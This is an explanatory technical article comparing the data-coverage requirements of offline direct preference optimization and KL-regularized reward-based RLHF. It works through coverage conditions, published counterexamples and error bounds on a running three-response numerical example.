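# How much preference-data coverage offline direct preference optimization needs compared with reward-based RLHF

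## What do RLHF and DPO learn from, and what is coverage?

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model, after pretraining on a large body of text and, usually, supervised fine-tuning on example answers. People compare pairs of responses and mark the better one, and developers use those marks to change which responses the model tends to give. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, a network that scores each response, and then train the language model to score well while staying close to its starting version. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) in *Direct Preference Optimization*, skips the reward model and fits the language model directly to the marked pairs.

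In theory, RLHF and DPO aim at the same final model, and both start from the same fixed set of comparisons. That set always contains only a tiny fraction of the texts a language model could write. In learning theory, coverage is how well the responses in the data match those a trained model might produce, and the theoretical argument that RLHF and DPO differ depends on it.

### Prompts, policies and preference pairs

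A prompt x is the model's input, and a response y is its complete output. A policy π is a language model viewed as a rule that assigns each response a probability, π(y|x), given the prompt. The theory treats a whole response as one choice rather than a sequence of tokens. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) call this a reasonable simplification in *The Importance of Online Data*, because sampling from the model is the only source of randomness between one token and the next. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before preference training, normally produced by supervised fine-tuning.

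To build the data, developers take a prompt, draw two responses to it and ask a person which is better. Each comparison gives a triple of the prompt x, the preferred response y⁺ and the rejected response y⁻. In most of the theorems, both responses come from the reference policy. In practice, developers often reuse a public dataset whose responses some other model wrote. Rafailov and colleagues then advise training a substitute reference policy on the preferred responses, to bring it closer to the model that wrote them. Strictly, coverage concerns the distribution that produced the responses in the data, so it can be described in terms of the reference policy only when that policy produced them.

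The theory also needs an account of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every response has a true reward r(x, y) and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73.1% chance. The model cannot represent cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, although real preferences are sometimes cyclic.

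All the definitions use the same example, a single prompt with three possible responses. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001, and their true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The first response is good. The other two are equally worthless, but the second is common and the third is very rare. In a dataset of 1,000 pairs, the third response appears about twice on average and has roughly a one in seven chance of not appearing at all.

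### The objective the two methods share

Reward alone is a poor target, because a learned reward is reliable only near the responses it came from. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

J(π) = E_π[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here E_π is the average over prompts and over responses drawn from π, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over those same responses. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from the reference policy, so a smaller β lets the trained policy move further from the reference to get higher reward.

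This problem has an exact solution:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x), the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving the formula for r and substituting the result into J shows that J(π) is the average of β log Z(x) minus β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). Only the KL term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies agree, so π_opt maximizes J.

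In the example, with β = 1 and natural logarithms, Z = 0.5e + 0.499 + 0.001 ≈ 1.859, and the optimal policy is about (0.731, 0.268, 0.0005). It multiplies the probability of the first response by 1.46. It multiplies the probabilities of the other two by 0.54, because they have the same reward, so the rare third response stays rare. The reference policy has J = 0.5. Always giving the first response raises the expected reward to 1, but the KL penalty of log 2 reduces J to 0.307. The optimal policy reaches J = 0.620 with a KL divergence of only 0.11 from the reference policy. Always giving the third response would give J ≈ −6.9. The optimal policy depends heavily on β. At β = 0.1, it gives the first response more than 99.99% of the time.

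### From the reward loss to the DPO loss

Nobody knows the true reward, so reward-based RLHF estimates it from the pairs. Its first step chooses the reward model that makes the recorded choices most likely under Bradley–Terry, which means minimizing the average of

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

This step is ordinary supervised learning on the stored pairs and draws no new responses. The second step maximizes J with the learned reward in place of the true one, usually with a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm updates the policy to favor responses that score high after the KL penalty. These responses are unlabeled online samples, "online" because they come from the policy as it stands during training and "unlabeled" because no person judges them. RLHF therefore learns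 about human preferences only from the offline pairs, as DPO does.

DPO gets rid of the second step by running the closed-form solution backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

So each reward corresponds to an optimal policy, and one can read the reward off the policy. The awkward part is Z(x), a sum over every response the model could produce, which is far too expensive to compute. But the reward loss uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same in both. It drops out. What remains, with the policy in training written as π, is the DPO loss:

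−log σ( β log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)) ).

The policy's implicit reward is β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). Training raises it for preferred responses relative to rejected ones, and Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient gives a pair more weight the more wrongly the current policy ranks it. Computing the loss for a pair requires only the probabilities of its two stored responses under the policy and the reference model, so DPO never samples a response from the policy it is training.

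DPO's loss is still a maximum-likelihood fit. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that every policy, together with the reference policy, implies a set of preference probabilities, and DPO picks the policy whose implied probabilities best explain the recorded choices. The optimal policy implies the true preference probabilities, so learning one amounts to learning the other. DPO and RLHF are equivalent in this sense, but only if the fitted reward is correct for every response, and Song and colleagues object that no supervised learning method can guarantee that. A fit to data can be accurate only on average, over responses like those in the data.

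Z(x) is one case of a general fact about rewards. Suppose we add to every reward a number c(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the response, so that the example's rewards become 11, 10 and 10. This changes neither the differences between rewards nor the Bradley–Terry probabilities. The optimal policy also stays the same, because J changes by the same amount for every policy. In the closed form, a factor exp(c(x)/β) appears in both the numerator and Z(x) and cancels. Preference data therefore cannot determine the absolute level of reward for a prompt, and neither method needs it. In the theorems, an accurate reward is one that is accurate up to such a shift.

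### Why the direction of the KL penalty matters

KL divergence is not symmetric. The penalty in J is the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which averages over responses from the trained policy π. The forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages log(π_ref(y|x) / π(y|x)) over responses from the reference policy. One can estimate the forward KL from stored reference responses by computing their probabilities under the trained policy. Estimating the reverse KL requires fresh samples from the trained policy, because that policy changes with every training step.

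Suppose that in the three-response example training goes wrong and moves 38.6% of the probability onto the third response, leaving the first two in their old proportions. The reverse KL is now 2.0. Stored reference responses would nearly always be the first or second response, which the new policy gives less probability than the reference does, so averaging the log-ratio over them would give about −0.48. This average misses the drift because the reference policy gives the third response only once in a thousand draws. In principle, one could correct for this by weighting each stored response by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference. But the estimate would then depend almost entirely on the rare third response, which would have a weight of 386.

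The second step of RLHF samples from the current policy, so it can measure the reverse KL and penalize it. DPO comes from the same reverse-KL objective, but its loss compares π with π_ref only on responses in the dataset.

### Three coverage conditions

The weight of 386 is a density ratio: the probability of a response under some policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. Density ratios matter because they determine how far an error can grow when one moves from the data to a new policy. For any policy π,

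average squared error under π ≤ (largest density ratio of π) × (average squared error under π_ref).

A reward model's accuracy depends on which policy's responses it scores. For example, a reward model might be right about the first two responses but rate the third at 1 when its true reward is 0. Its mean squared error is 0.001 over reference responses, 1 for a policy that always gives the third response, and about 0.0005 for the optimal policy.

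A coverage condition is a bound on density ratios, and the conditions differ in which policies the bound has to hold for.

Global coverage, also called all-policy concentrability, requires a single bound that holds for every policy, including one that always gives the response least likely under the reference policy. The coefficient is therefore one over the smallest reference probability, which is 1/0.001 = 1,000 in the example. With N possible responses, at least one has reference probability 1/N or less, so the coefficient is at least N. This makes the requirement severe for language, where there are about 10^94 possible texts of just 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The coefficient may be lower if we consider a smaller set of policies or if responses share structure.

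KL-ball coverage asks for a bound only over policies within some reverse KL of the reference policy. Song and colleagues set the radius at 2R′/β, where R′ is the largest reward, in absolute value, that the reward model can output. With R′ = 1 and β = 1 the radius is 2. To find the coefficient, ask how much probability q a policy can put on the third response before it leaves the ball. The cheapest way to do it keeps the other two in their reference proportions, and the reverse KL is then

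q log(q / 0.001) + (1 − q) log((1 − q) / 0.999),

which reaches 2 at q ≈ 0.386. The density ratio there is about 386. That is an improvement on 1,000, though not a dramatic one. The optimal policy, at a KL of 0.11, lies far inside the ball, yet the condition also has to hold for policies at the edge.

Single-policy coverage, or single-policy concentrability, requires a bound on the density ratio for one comparison policy, usually the optimal one. In the example, the optimal policy's largest density ratio is 1.46.

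All these figures use the largest ratio over responses. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, work with an average, the L₁ coverage coefficient:

C(π) = E_π[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ].

The average form never exceeds the maximum form. It equals 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence between the policy and the reference, when that divergence is defined with a factor of one half. For the optimal policy, it is 0.731 × 1.462 + 0.269 × 0.538 ≈ 1.21. It also bounds errors: the mean absolute error under π is at most the square root of the product of C(π) and the mean squared error under π_ref.

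| Condition | Policies the bound must hold for | Maximum form | Average form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global coverage | all | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| KL-ball coverage, radius 2 | all within reverse KL 2 of the reference | about 386 | about 149 |
| Single-policy coverage | the optimal policy only | about 1.46 | about 1.21 |

The average form also appears in a limit that applies to every algorithm. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies how to choose a good response using an imperfect reward model and samples from a base policy, and proves a lower bound of nearly the same shape as the upper bound above. For any algorithm, there are cases where it falls short of a comparison policy by at least ¼√(C × MSE), where MSE is the reward model's mean squared error and C (16 or more in this result) caps the comparison policy's coefficient. So no algorithm can make up for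 weak coverage of the comparison policy in every case.

KL-ball coverage, the least familiar of the conditions, can get much worse as a response becomes rarer under the reference policy, then improve when the response's probability reaches zero. Suppose the reference probability of the third response falls from one in a thousand to one in a million. A policy in the ball can now give that response at most 17.9% of the time, about half as often as before, but the density ratio at that point is about 179,000. Single-policy coverage hardly changes. Song and colleagues note that a limit on reverse KL keeps the density ratio finite but allows it to be exponentially large, so they have to assume that the coefficient is reasonably small. If the third response has reference probability exactly zero, any policy that ever gives it has infinite reverse KL and is outside the ball. With reference probabilities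 (0.5, 0.5, 0), the KL-ball coefficient therefore drops to 2, while global coverage fails.

Two differences in usage between papers can mislead readers. Song and colleagues judge a policy by J, which includes the penalty. Huang and colleagues, in the paper on KL-regularization, judge it by true expected reward alone, and their comparison policy can be any policy. The best policy by that standard always gives the first response, and its coverage coefficient is 2 in both forms. Huang and colleagues also use "single-policy concentrability" to name a guarantee that the amount of data an algorithm needs grows with the comparison policy's coefficient, not with the largest coefficient of any policy.

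The other difference is in the meaning of "coverage". *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's response coverage as one over the probability that it gives a best response, averaged over prompts. This is the expected number of tries needed to get a best response, so in the example it is 2. Response coverage is close to single-policy coverage, and the number of tries is a useful intuition for it, but it measures how readily a model produces good answers, not how badly a learned reward might mislead on the others.

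### The 2024 claim

Song and colleagues show that when global coverage fails, a policy can fit the data accurately by DPO's criterion and still have an objective value of minus infinity. They also show that reward-based RLHF with a bounded reward model needs only partial coverage, and that the upper bound on its shortfall from the optimal policy grows with the partial-coverage coefficient.

Partial coverage in that claim means KL-ball coverage, but some later accounts define it differently. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), defines it as coverage of the optimal policy only and credits Song and colleagues with proving that online methods need no more than that. Song and colleagues did not prove this. They raise as an open question whether single-policy coverage is enough, and conjecture that it is not for RLHF with a KL penalty. In the three-response example,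 the survey's definition would give a coefficient of 1.46 instead of 386.

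## Why can offline DPO fail on responses the data do not cover?

DPO's loss compares two stored responses at a time, so it constrains how probable they are relative to each other but not their total probability. If a response never appears in the data, a policy can move probability to it from all the others, keeping the ratios between them the same, without changing the loss.

### From a simple counterexample to a proof

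Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave an early version of this argument in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*. In their example, the reference policy gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and a third a probability of zero. The dataset is a single comparison, in which the first response is preferred to the second. If the trained policy gives these two responses probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β), which reaches its minimum of zero whenever b = 0 and a is positive. The policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) therefore minimizes the loss, even though 90% of the time it gives the third response, which does not appear in the data. Reward-based RLHF cannot produce this policy, because its closed-form solution multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor, so a probability of zero stays zero. Xu and colleagues conclude that every policy RLHF can reach also minimizes the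 DPO loss, but that some policies that minimize the DPO loss cannot be reached by RLHF.

One could blame the data for this. In the single comparison the first response wins every time, and under Bradley–Terry a certain win implies an infinite difference in reward. Song and colleagues object to earlier counterexamples on this ground, and also because those examples let the implicit reward be wrong by any amount. Their own result, Proposition 4.1, assumes a bounded true reward. It also assumes that the DPO policy's implicit reward is nearly right on responses from the reference policy:

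E_ref[ (β log(π(y) · Z / π_ref(y)) − r(y))² ] ≤ ε.

Here E_ref is the average over reference responses and Z is the normalizing constant of the optimal policy. This assumption is generous because it requires even the absolute level of reward to be correct, and preference data cannot determine that level. The proposition is that whenever global coverage fails, some policy meets the condition and still has J(π) = −∞.

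The proof again uses three responses, no prompt, and a reference policy that gives the third response zero probability. The optimal policy gives the third response zero too, and its implicit reward is exactly right for the other two. Now shrink both of those probabilities by the same factor:

π(y₁) = e^(−√ε/β) · π_opt(y₁),

π(y₂) = e^(−√ε/β) · π_opt(y₂).

Taking logarithms shows that the implicit reward is now too low by √ε for each response. The mean squared error is therefore exactly ε, and the policy meets the condition. But the two probabilities add up to only e^(−√ε/β), which is less than 1, and the rest has to go to the third response. The reverse KL then contains the term π(y₃) log(π(y₃)/0), which is infinite. Since the reward is bounded, nothing can offset the penalty, and J(π) = −∞. (The printed proof divides by Z where it should multiply. The conclusion is unaffected.)

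With rewards of 1, 0 and 0, β = 1 and a reference policy of (0.5, 0.5, 0), the optimal policy is (0.731, 0.269, 0). With ε = 0.01, the policy in the proof is about (0.662, 0.243, 0.095). Reducing ε to 0.0001 cuts the third response's probability to about 1%, but J is minus infinity whenever that probability is above zero.

The DPO loss on its own permits far larger shifts than the proof uses. It depends only on the difference between two implicit rewards, so a factor common to both probabilities cancels, however small it is. For any s from 0 up to but not including 1, the policy

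(0.731(1 − s), 0.269(1 − s), s)

implies that the first response beats the second 73.1% of the time, which is the true figure. All these policies have the same expected loss, about 0.582 for each comparison of the two responses, and no policy has a lower one. At s = 0 the policy is optimal. At s = 0.9 it gives the third response nine times in ten.

More data of the same kind cannot break the tie. Infinitely many comparisons would give developers the exact ratio between the first two responses, but none would include the third. Developers would need responses from another source.

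Offline training can fail on uncovered responses even when the true reward is known. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) study a loss that replaces the preference labels with scores from a reward model. It trains the policy so that the difference between two responses' implicit rewards matches the difference between their scores. They prove that minimizing this loss with the true reward gives the optimal policy, but their proof assumes that the reference policy and the training pairs both cover every response. If the pairs contain only the first two responses, this loss also has the same value for every s. The failure arises because a loss on stored pairs leaves part of the policy undetermined.

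### When the missing response is only rare

In the running example, the third response has a reference probability of 0.001 instead of zero. A dataset of 500 pairs contains 1,000 responses, so the chance that the third response never appears is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. If it never appears, DPO has the same tie as before. The table compares the reference and optimal policies with a "drifted" policy that has moved 90% of its probability to the third response.

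| Policy | Probabilities | Implied chance that the first response beats the second | Expected reward | Reverse KL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | (0.5, 0.499, 0.001) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Optimal | (0.731, 0.268, 0.0005) | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.11 | 0.620 |
| Drifted | (0.073, 0.027, 0.9) | 0.731 | 0.073 | 5.9 | −5.83 |

The drifted policy fits the data as well as the optimal one, yet it is much worse than the reference policy it started from. Its density ratio on the third response is 900. In a real sample, the first response would win slightly more or less than 73.1% of the time, so the best-fitting ratio would change a little, but the two policies would still fit equally well.

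More data helps here, unlike in the zero-probability case. With 5,000 pairs, the chance that the third response never appears falls to about 1 in 22,000. But a single appearance can do more harm than none. If the third response appears once, it wins about 38% of the time. When it wins, no other comparison limits how highly the policy should rank it, so the DPO loss keeps falling as the response's probability rises toward 1. The data limit that probability from both above and below only after the response has both won and lost.

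Song and colleagues also prove that global coverage is sufficient. If the coverage coefficient is C, a DPO policy's shortfall from the optimum is at most of order C√ε. In the running example C is 1,000, so the bound is small only if ε is well below one millionth. The drifted policy shows why ordinary accuracy is not enough. Its implicit reward for the third response is 9.7 too high relative to the other two, but the mean squared error (allowing for a shift) is only about 0.09 because that response is so rare under the reference policy.

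### IPO and forward KL

Identity preference optimization (IPO) is an offline method that uses a squared loss instead of DPO's logistic one. For a pair with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, the loss is

(h − 1/(2β))², where h = log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)).

Unlike DPO, IPO does not push the ratio between two responses toward infinity, even when one wins every recorded comparison, because its target for h is finite. This removes the problem in the single-comparison example, and Fisch and colleagues describe IPO as more robust than DPO for this kind of reason.

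IPO does not remove the problem of missing responses. In Proposition 4.2, Song and colleagues assume that the IPO policy exactly minimizes the expected loss, a stronger assumption than the one they make for DPO, and again find a policy with J(π) = −∞. The reference policy in the proof is (0.5, 0.5, 0). If people prefer the first response to the second with probability p, the expected loss is lowest when h for that pair equals (p − ½)/β. (The printed proof has p/β, which changes the ratio but not the argument.) With p = 0.731 and β = 1, the first response should be 1.26 times as probable as the second. The policies (0.558, 0.442, 0) and (0.056, 0.044, 0.9) both satisfy this, and so does every policy in between. Any of these policies that gives the third response nonzero probability has infinite reverse KL, because the reference policy gives it zero.

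DPO and IPO share the weakness because both losses depend on the policy only through h, as Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explicit Preference Optimization*. Song and colleagues conjecture that other offline contrastive methods fail in the same way. In the three-response case, this is true of any loss that depends only on h, because multiplying both probabilities by the same factor leaves h unchanged. Hu and colleagues also consider losses that replace the logarithm in h with another increasing function. A common factor does not generally cancel in those losses, so the argument does not directly apply to them.

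The forward KL, which averages over reference responses, is only about 2.4 for the drifted policy, but Proposition B.2 shows that DPO does not limit it in general. The counterexample includes a response with reference probability 1/n⁴. The policy's implicit reward is too high by n for that response and exactly right for all others, so the mean squared error is n² · (1/n⁴) = 1/n², which shrinks as n grows. But an error of n in the reward multiplies the response's weight in the policy by e^(n/β), which soon outweighs the factor of 1/n⁴. The rare response ends up with nearly all the probability, and the forward KL grows without limit because the common responses lose almost all of theirs.

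For β = 1 and true rewards between 0 and 1, the forward KL is at least roughly n − 4 log n − 1. At n = 100, the rare response has a reference probability of one in 100 million and the mean squared error is 0.0001, yet the forward KL is above 80. Even when every response has nonzero probability and the average error looks negligible, an extremely rare response can make the forward KL almost arbitrarily large.

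### How much does "necessary" claim?

Song and colleagues call global coverage necessary for DPO. Their Proposition 4.1 shows that without it, at least one of the policies that fit the data well is terrible. This is weaker than showing that DPO always fails without global coverage, because the optimal policy also fits the data well. A low DPO loss alone therefore can't guarantee a good policy, but training might still find one.

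Whether training reaches the drifted policy depends on where it starts, the optimizer and how the policy's parameters determine its probabilities. Suppose that each response in the running example has its own logit, the number that a softmax function turns into a probability, and that the third response is absent from the data. Training starts at the reference policy and uses plain gradient descent. Each comparison of the first two responses raises one logit and lowers the other by the same amount, while the third logit does not change. If the first response wins 73.1% of the comparisons, training ends at about (0.731, 0.268, 0.0009), which is very close to the optimal policy. Gradient descent does not approach the drifted policy, even though that policy has an equally low loss.

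In other experiments, DPO raised the probability of responses the data did not cover. Song and colleagues simulated 500 responses whose rewards were unrelated to one another and generated 10,000 preference pairs from only half of them. Over 5,000 training iterations, DPO raised the average probability of the responses outside the data, whose rewards could be arbitrarily bad. Xu and colleagues trained a small neural network on eight prompts and eight possible responses, with only some of the pairs in the data. In one case, DPO raised the probability of an uncovered response from 0.11 under the reference policy to 0.23. Both problems are small and artificial, and the probability in the second only about doubled, but they show that such increases can happen in training as well as in a proof.

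Fisch and colleagues give a stronger reason to take the bad minimizers seriously. They assume that the reference policy gives every response positive probability, no response appears in more than one pair, and each response has its own parameter. Every preferred response has then won its only comparison, so the DPO loss keeps falling as the ratio of preferred to rejected probability in each pair grows. The loss reaches its lower limit at any policy that gives every rejected response zero probability and every preferred response positive probability, however small. Such a policy can put nearly all its probability on responses that appear nowhere in the data. Changing β affects how fast training approaches one of these policies but does not rule any of them out. Real preference training is fairly similar, since datasets often have just one judgment per pair and models have billions of parameters.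 This failure is partly due to the small sample, though, whereas Proposition 4.1 holds even with unlimited data from the reference policy.

Fisch and colleagues also analyze a case in which gradient descent does move toward a bad solution. They use a bag-of-words policy, which scores a text by its word counts and ignores word order. If the vocabulary has five words and "the cat sat" is preferred to "the dog ran", training raises the scores of "cat" and "sat", lowers those of "dog" and "ran", and leaves "the" unchanged. Soon "cat cat cat" is more probable than "the cat sat", because it has three favored words instead of two. As training continues, the probability of "the" goes to zero, and so does the probability of the preferred sentence. More generally, they prove that each step lowers an upper bound on the preferred response's probability when the two responses differ in their counts of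 more than one word. Real language models are less crude, but the mechanism is plausible wherever a preferred and a rejected response share most of their words.

The proposition also requires the policy class to contain the bad policy. If responses share features, the model may be unable to raise one response's probability without changing the probability ratios between others, and the tie may then disappear.

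Language models normally choose each token with a softmax, which gives every string a probability above zero. With finitely many prompts and responses, global coverage then always holds with some finite coefficient, so Proposition 4.1, read literally, does not apply. The KL penalty is finite too, but it can still be large. With 10^94 possible texts, a policy that always produced the text least likely under the reference policy would have a reverse KL of at least 216. At β = 0.05, the value Song and colleagues use in their experiments, the penalty would be at least 10.8, which a reward between 0 and 1 could not offset.

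The infinite penalty and the tie in the loss also have different causes. In the proof, the reference policy both generates the data and defines the KL penalty. When developers reuse pairs that another model wrote, the data may lack a response that the reference policy can produce. DPO's loss still doesn't determine that response's probability, but the KL penalty for moving probability to it is finite.

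Huang and colleagues, in their paper on KL-regularization, exclude the zero-probability case by definition. They write DPO as maximizing a log-likelihood and set this objective to minus infinity for any policy that can give a response the reference policy never gives. The policy in the proof of Proposition 4.1 is then no longer a DPO solution. An ordinary implementation would not enforce this rule, because it computes probability ratios only for stored responses. The rule also excludes no policy when the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, as Huang and colleagues assume. The drifted policy in the running example is still a valid solution.

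## Why does RLHF with a KL penalty need less coverage than DPO?

Song and colleagues prove that, under extra assumptions, RLHF does better than DPO on the same data, which the counterexamples for DPO alone don't show. They use almost the same argument to bound the shortfall in J for both methods. They first bound the shortfall by the error in the reward, then bound that error on the responses in the data, and finally extend the bound to the responses that the policies generate. Only the last step uses coverage. DPO needs global coverage for this step, but KL-ball coverage is enough for RLHF because its theorem also assumes a bounded reward model.

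### From a wrong reward to a worse policy

Write r for the true reward, r̂ for the learned one, and Ĵ for the objective J with r̂ in place of r. The trained policy π̂ maximizes Ĵ. Its shortfall from the optimal policy splits into three differences:

J(π_opt) − J(π̂) = [J(π_opt) − Ĵ(π_opt)] + [Ĵ(π_opt) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle difference cannot be positive, because no policy has a higher Ĵ than π̂. In each of the other two, a single policy pays the same KL penalty under both objectives, so the penalties cancel and only the rewards remain. This gives Lemma A.1:

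J(π_opt) − J(π̂) ≤ E[ (r(y₁) − r̂(y₁)) − (r(y₂) − r̂(y₂)) ],

where y₁ comes from π_opt and y₂ from π̂. Training does harm when the learned reward underrates what the optimal policy would give, or overrates what the trained policy gives. An error common to all responses cancels.

The lemma also applies to DPO, which never fits a separate reward. Every policy exactly maximizes the objective built from its own implicit reward, so we can take r̂ to be that implicit reward. In the running example, the drifted policy's implicit reward for the third response is 9.7 too high relative to the other two. The drifted policy gives that response 90% of the time and the optimal policy almost never does, so the lemma's bound is about 8.7. The actual shortfall is 0.620 + 5.83 = 6.45. The gap between the bound and the shortfall is the middle difference, which the lemma drops.

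### How accurate is the reward on the data?

For the reward error, Song and colleagues borrow a result from *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024), which they restate as Lemma A.2. Suppose the fit chooses among |R| candidate reward functions, one of them the true reward, and the data contain N pairs drawn from the reference policy. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

E_ref[ (r(y₁) − r(y₂) − r̂(y₁) + r̂(y₂))² ] ≤ c κ² log(|R|/δ) / N.

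Here both responses come from the reference policy, c is a constant, and κ measures how strongly the logistic function bends. Quadrupling the number of pairs cuts the mean squared error to a quarter and its square root to half.

The constant κ depends on the size of the rewards. A response whose reward is higher by 5 wins 99.3% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 10 wins 99.995%. Telling those two cases apart takes many comparisons, because the logistic curve is nearly flat there. If κ is the reciprocal of the curve's smallest slope across the possible reward differences, as is usual in such proofs, then for rewards between −R′ and R′ it grows roughly like e^(2R′).

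DPO's implicit rewards have no such limit, so the lemma gives no finite bound when the set of policies is unrestricted. Song and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a mean squared error of ε over reference responses for both methods. The mean squared error for the reward difference between two independent responses is then at most 2ε.

### Moving from the data to the policy

Lemma A.1 averages over responses from π_opt and π̂, but the error bound holds for responses from π_ref. To pass from one to the other, note first that an average is never larger than the square root of the average square. Then rewrite the average square as one over reference responses, weighting each response by its density ratio. There are two responses, so two density ratios appear. If neither can exceed C, the average square grows by a factor of at most C², and its root by at most C:

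J(π_opt) − J(π̂) ≤ C · √(2ε).

For DPO, the learned policy π̂ may be any policy that fits the data well, so C has to bound the density ratio of every policy. This condition is called global coverage, and under it Theorem 4.1 gives a bound of C√ε for DPO. Because ε shrinks like 1/N, where N is the number of preference pairs, the number of pairs needed for a given guarantee grows with C².

The bound is loose. For the drifted policy, whose mean squared error is 0.09 after allowing for a shift, it comes to about 435, when the true shortfall is 6.45. Most of the slack comes from treating the two responses together. One can instead bound the error under π_opt and the error under π̂ separately, and add them. Each part then contains the square root of one density ratio:

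J(π_opt) − J(π̂) ≤ √(C_opt · ε) + √(C_trained · ε),

where C_opt and C_trained are the largest density ratios of the two policies, and ε can be the error after the best shift. With ratios of 1.46 and 900, this gives about 9.6. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* uses coefficients of this milder sort, which never exceed the square root of the largest density ratio. Poor coverage therefore costs less than Theorem 4.1 suggests, but the requirement does not go away, since an infinite ratio has an infinite square root.

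### A bounded reward keeps RLHF in the KL ball

The theorem for RLHF adds one assumption: every reward the model can output lies between −R′ and R′. Lemma 4.1 then puts a ceiling of 2R′/β on the reverse KL of the RLHF policy. The proof starts from the closed-form solution, π̂ = π_ref · exp(r̂/β)/Z, which gives

KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref) = E_π̂[r̂/β] − log Z.

Z is the average of exp(r̂/β) over reference responses. The log of an average is at least the average of the logs (Jensen's inequality), so log Z ≥ E_ref[r̂/β]. Hence

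KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref) ≤ (E_π̂[r̂] − E_ref[r̂]) / β ≤ 2R′/β.

(The last line of the printed proof takes both averages under π̂. The second belongs under π_ref.)

The reference policy has a KL penalty of zero. Any other policy can raise the expected learned reward by at most 2R′, and its penalty is β times its KL divergence from the reference policy. A policy whose KL divergence exceeds 2R′/β therefore scores lower on Ĵ than the reference policy.

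This version of the argument doesn't need perfect optimization, because any policy that scores at least as well on Ĵ as the reference is inside the ball. If such a policy falls short of the maximum of Ĵ, Lemma A.1 holds with the shortfall added to the right-hand side.

The rest of the proof follows the one for DPO. The trained policy lies in the ball of radius 2R′/β, and so does the optimal policy, provided the true reward obeys the same bound. The KL-ball coefficient therefore limits both density ratios. This gives Theorem 4.2: RLHF's shortfall is at most of order C√ε, where C is now the KL-ball coefficient. (The printed proof has the symbol for global coverage at this step, evidently by mistake.)

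In the running example with R′ = 1 and β = 1, the coefficient falls from 1,000 to 386. It can never exceed the global one, because the policies in the ball are a subset of all policies. Song and colleagues conclude that the bound for RLHF is never worse than the bound for DPO and can be much better. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) adopts the same condition for the same reason, along with a version that uses the forward KL.

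Proving that RLHF needs less coverage than DPO requires both RLHF's smaller upper bound and the DPO counterexample, since DPO might do far better than its own bound. With a reference policy of (0.5, 0.5, 0), the KL-ball coefficient is 2, so RLHF falls short by at most 2√(2ε). On the same data, an equally accurate DPO policy can have an objective value of minus infinity.

### A direct cap on the density ratio

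The ball contains many policies that exact RLHF could never return. In the closed form, the density ratio of a response is exp(r̂(y)/β)/Z. The numerator is at most e^(R′/β). Z is an average of the same quantity over reference responses, so it is at least e^(−R′/β). It follows that

e^(−2R′/β) ≤ π̂(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ e^(2R′/β).

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove this for rewards between 0 and 1 in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, where the upper limit becomes e^(1/β). They remark that earlier work had largely overlooked it. The optimal policy obeys the same limit if the true reward has the same bound. The argument therefore needs no separate coverage assumption for exact RLHF on pairs from the reference policy, because e^(2R′/β) can serve as C for any reference policy.

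At R′ = 1 and β = 1, the cap is e², or about 7.4, compared with 386 for the ball. The ball's value is higher because the ball includes policies that are not exact RLHF solutions for any bounded reward. For example, a policy at the edge of the ball gives the third response 38.6% of the time. For RLHF to produce that policy, the third response's reward would have to be about 6.4 higher than the other two, but rewards between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2. No exact RLHF solution in this example has a reverse KL above about 0.33, although the ball has a radius of 2.

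The cap grows exponentially as β falls. The table shows how all three coefficients change in the running example, with R′ fixed at 1.

| β | Radius of the KL ball | Global coverage | KL-ball coverage | Cap, e^(2/β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1,000 | 386 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1,000 | about 671 | 55 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,981 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.4 × 10^17 |

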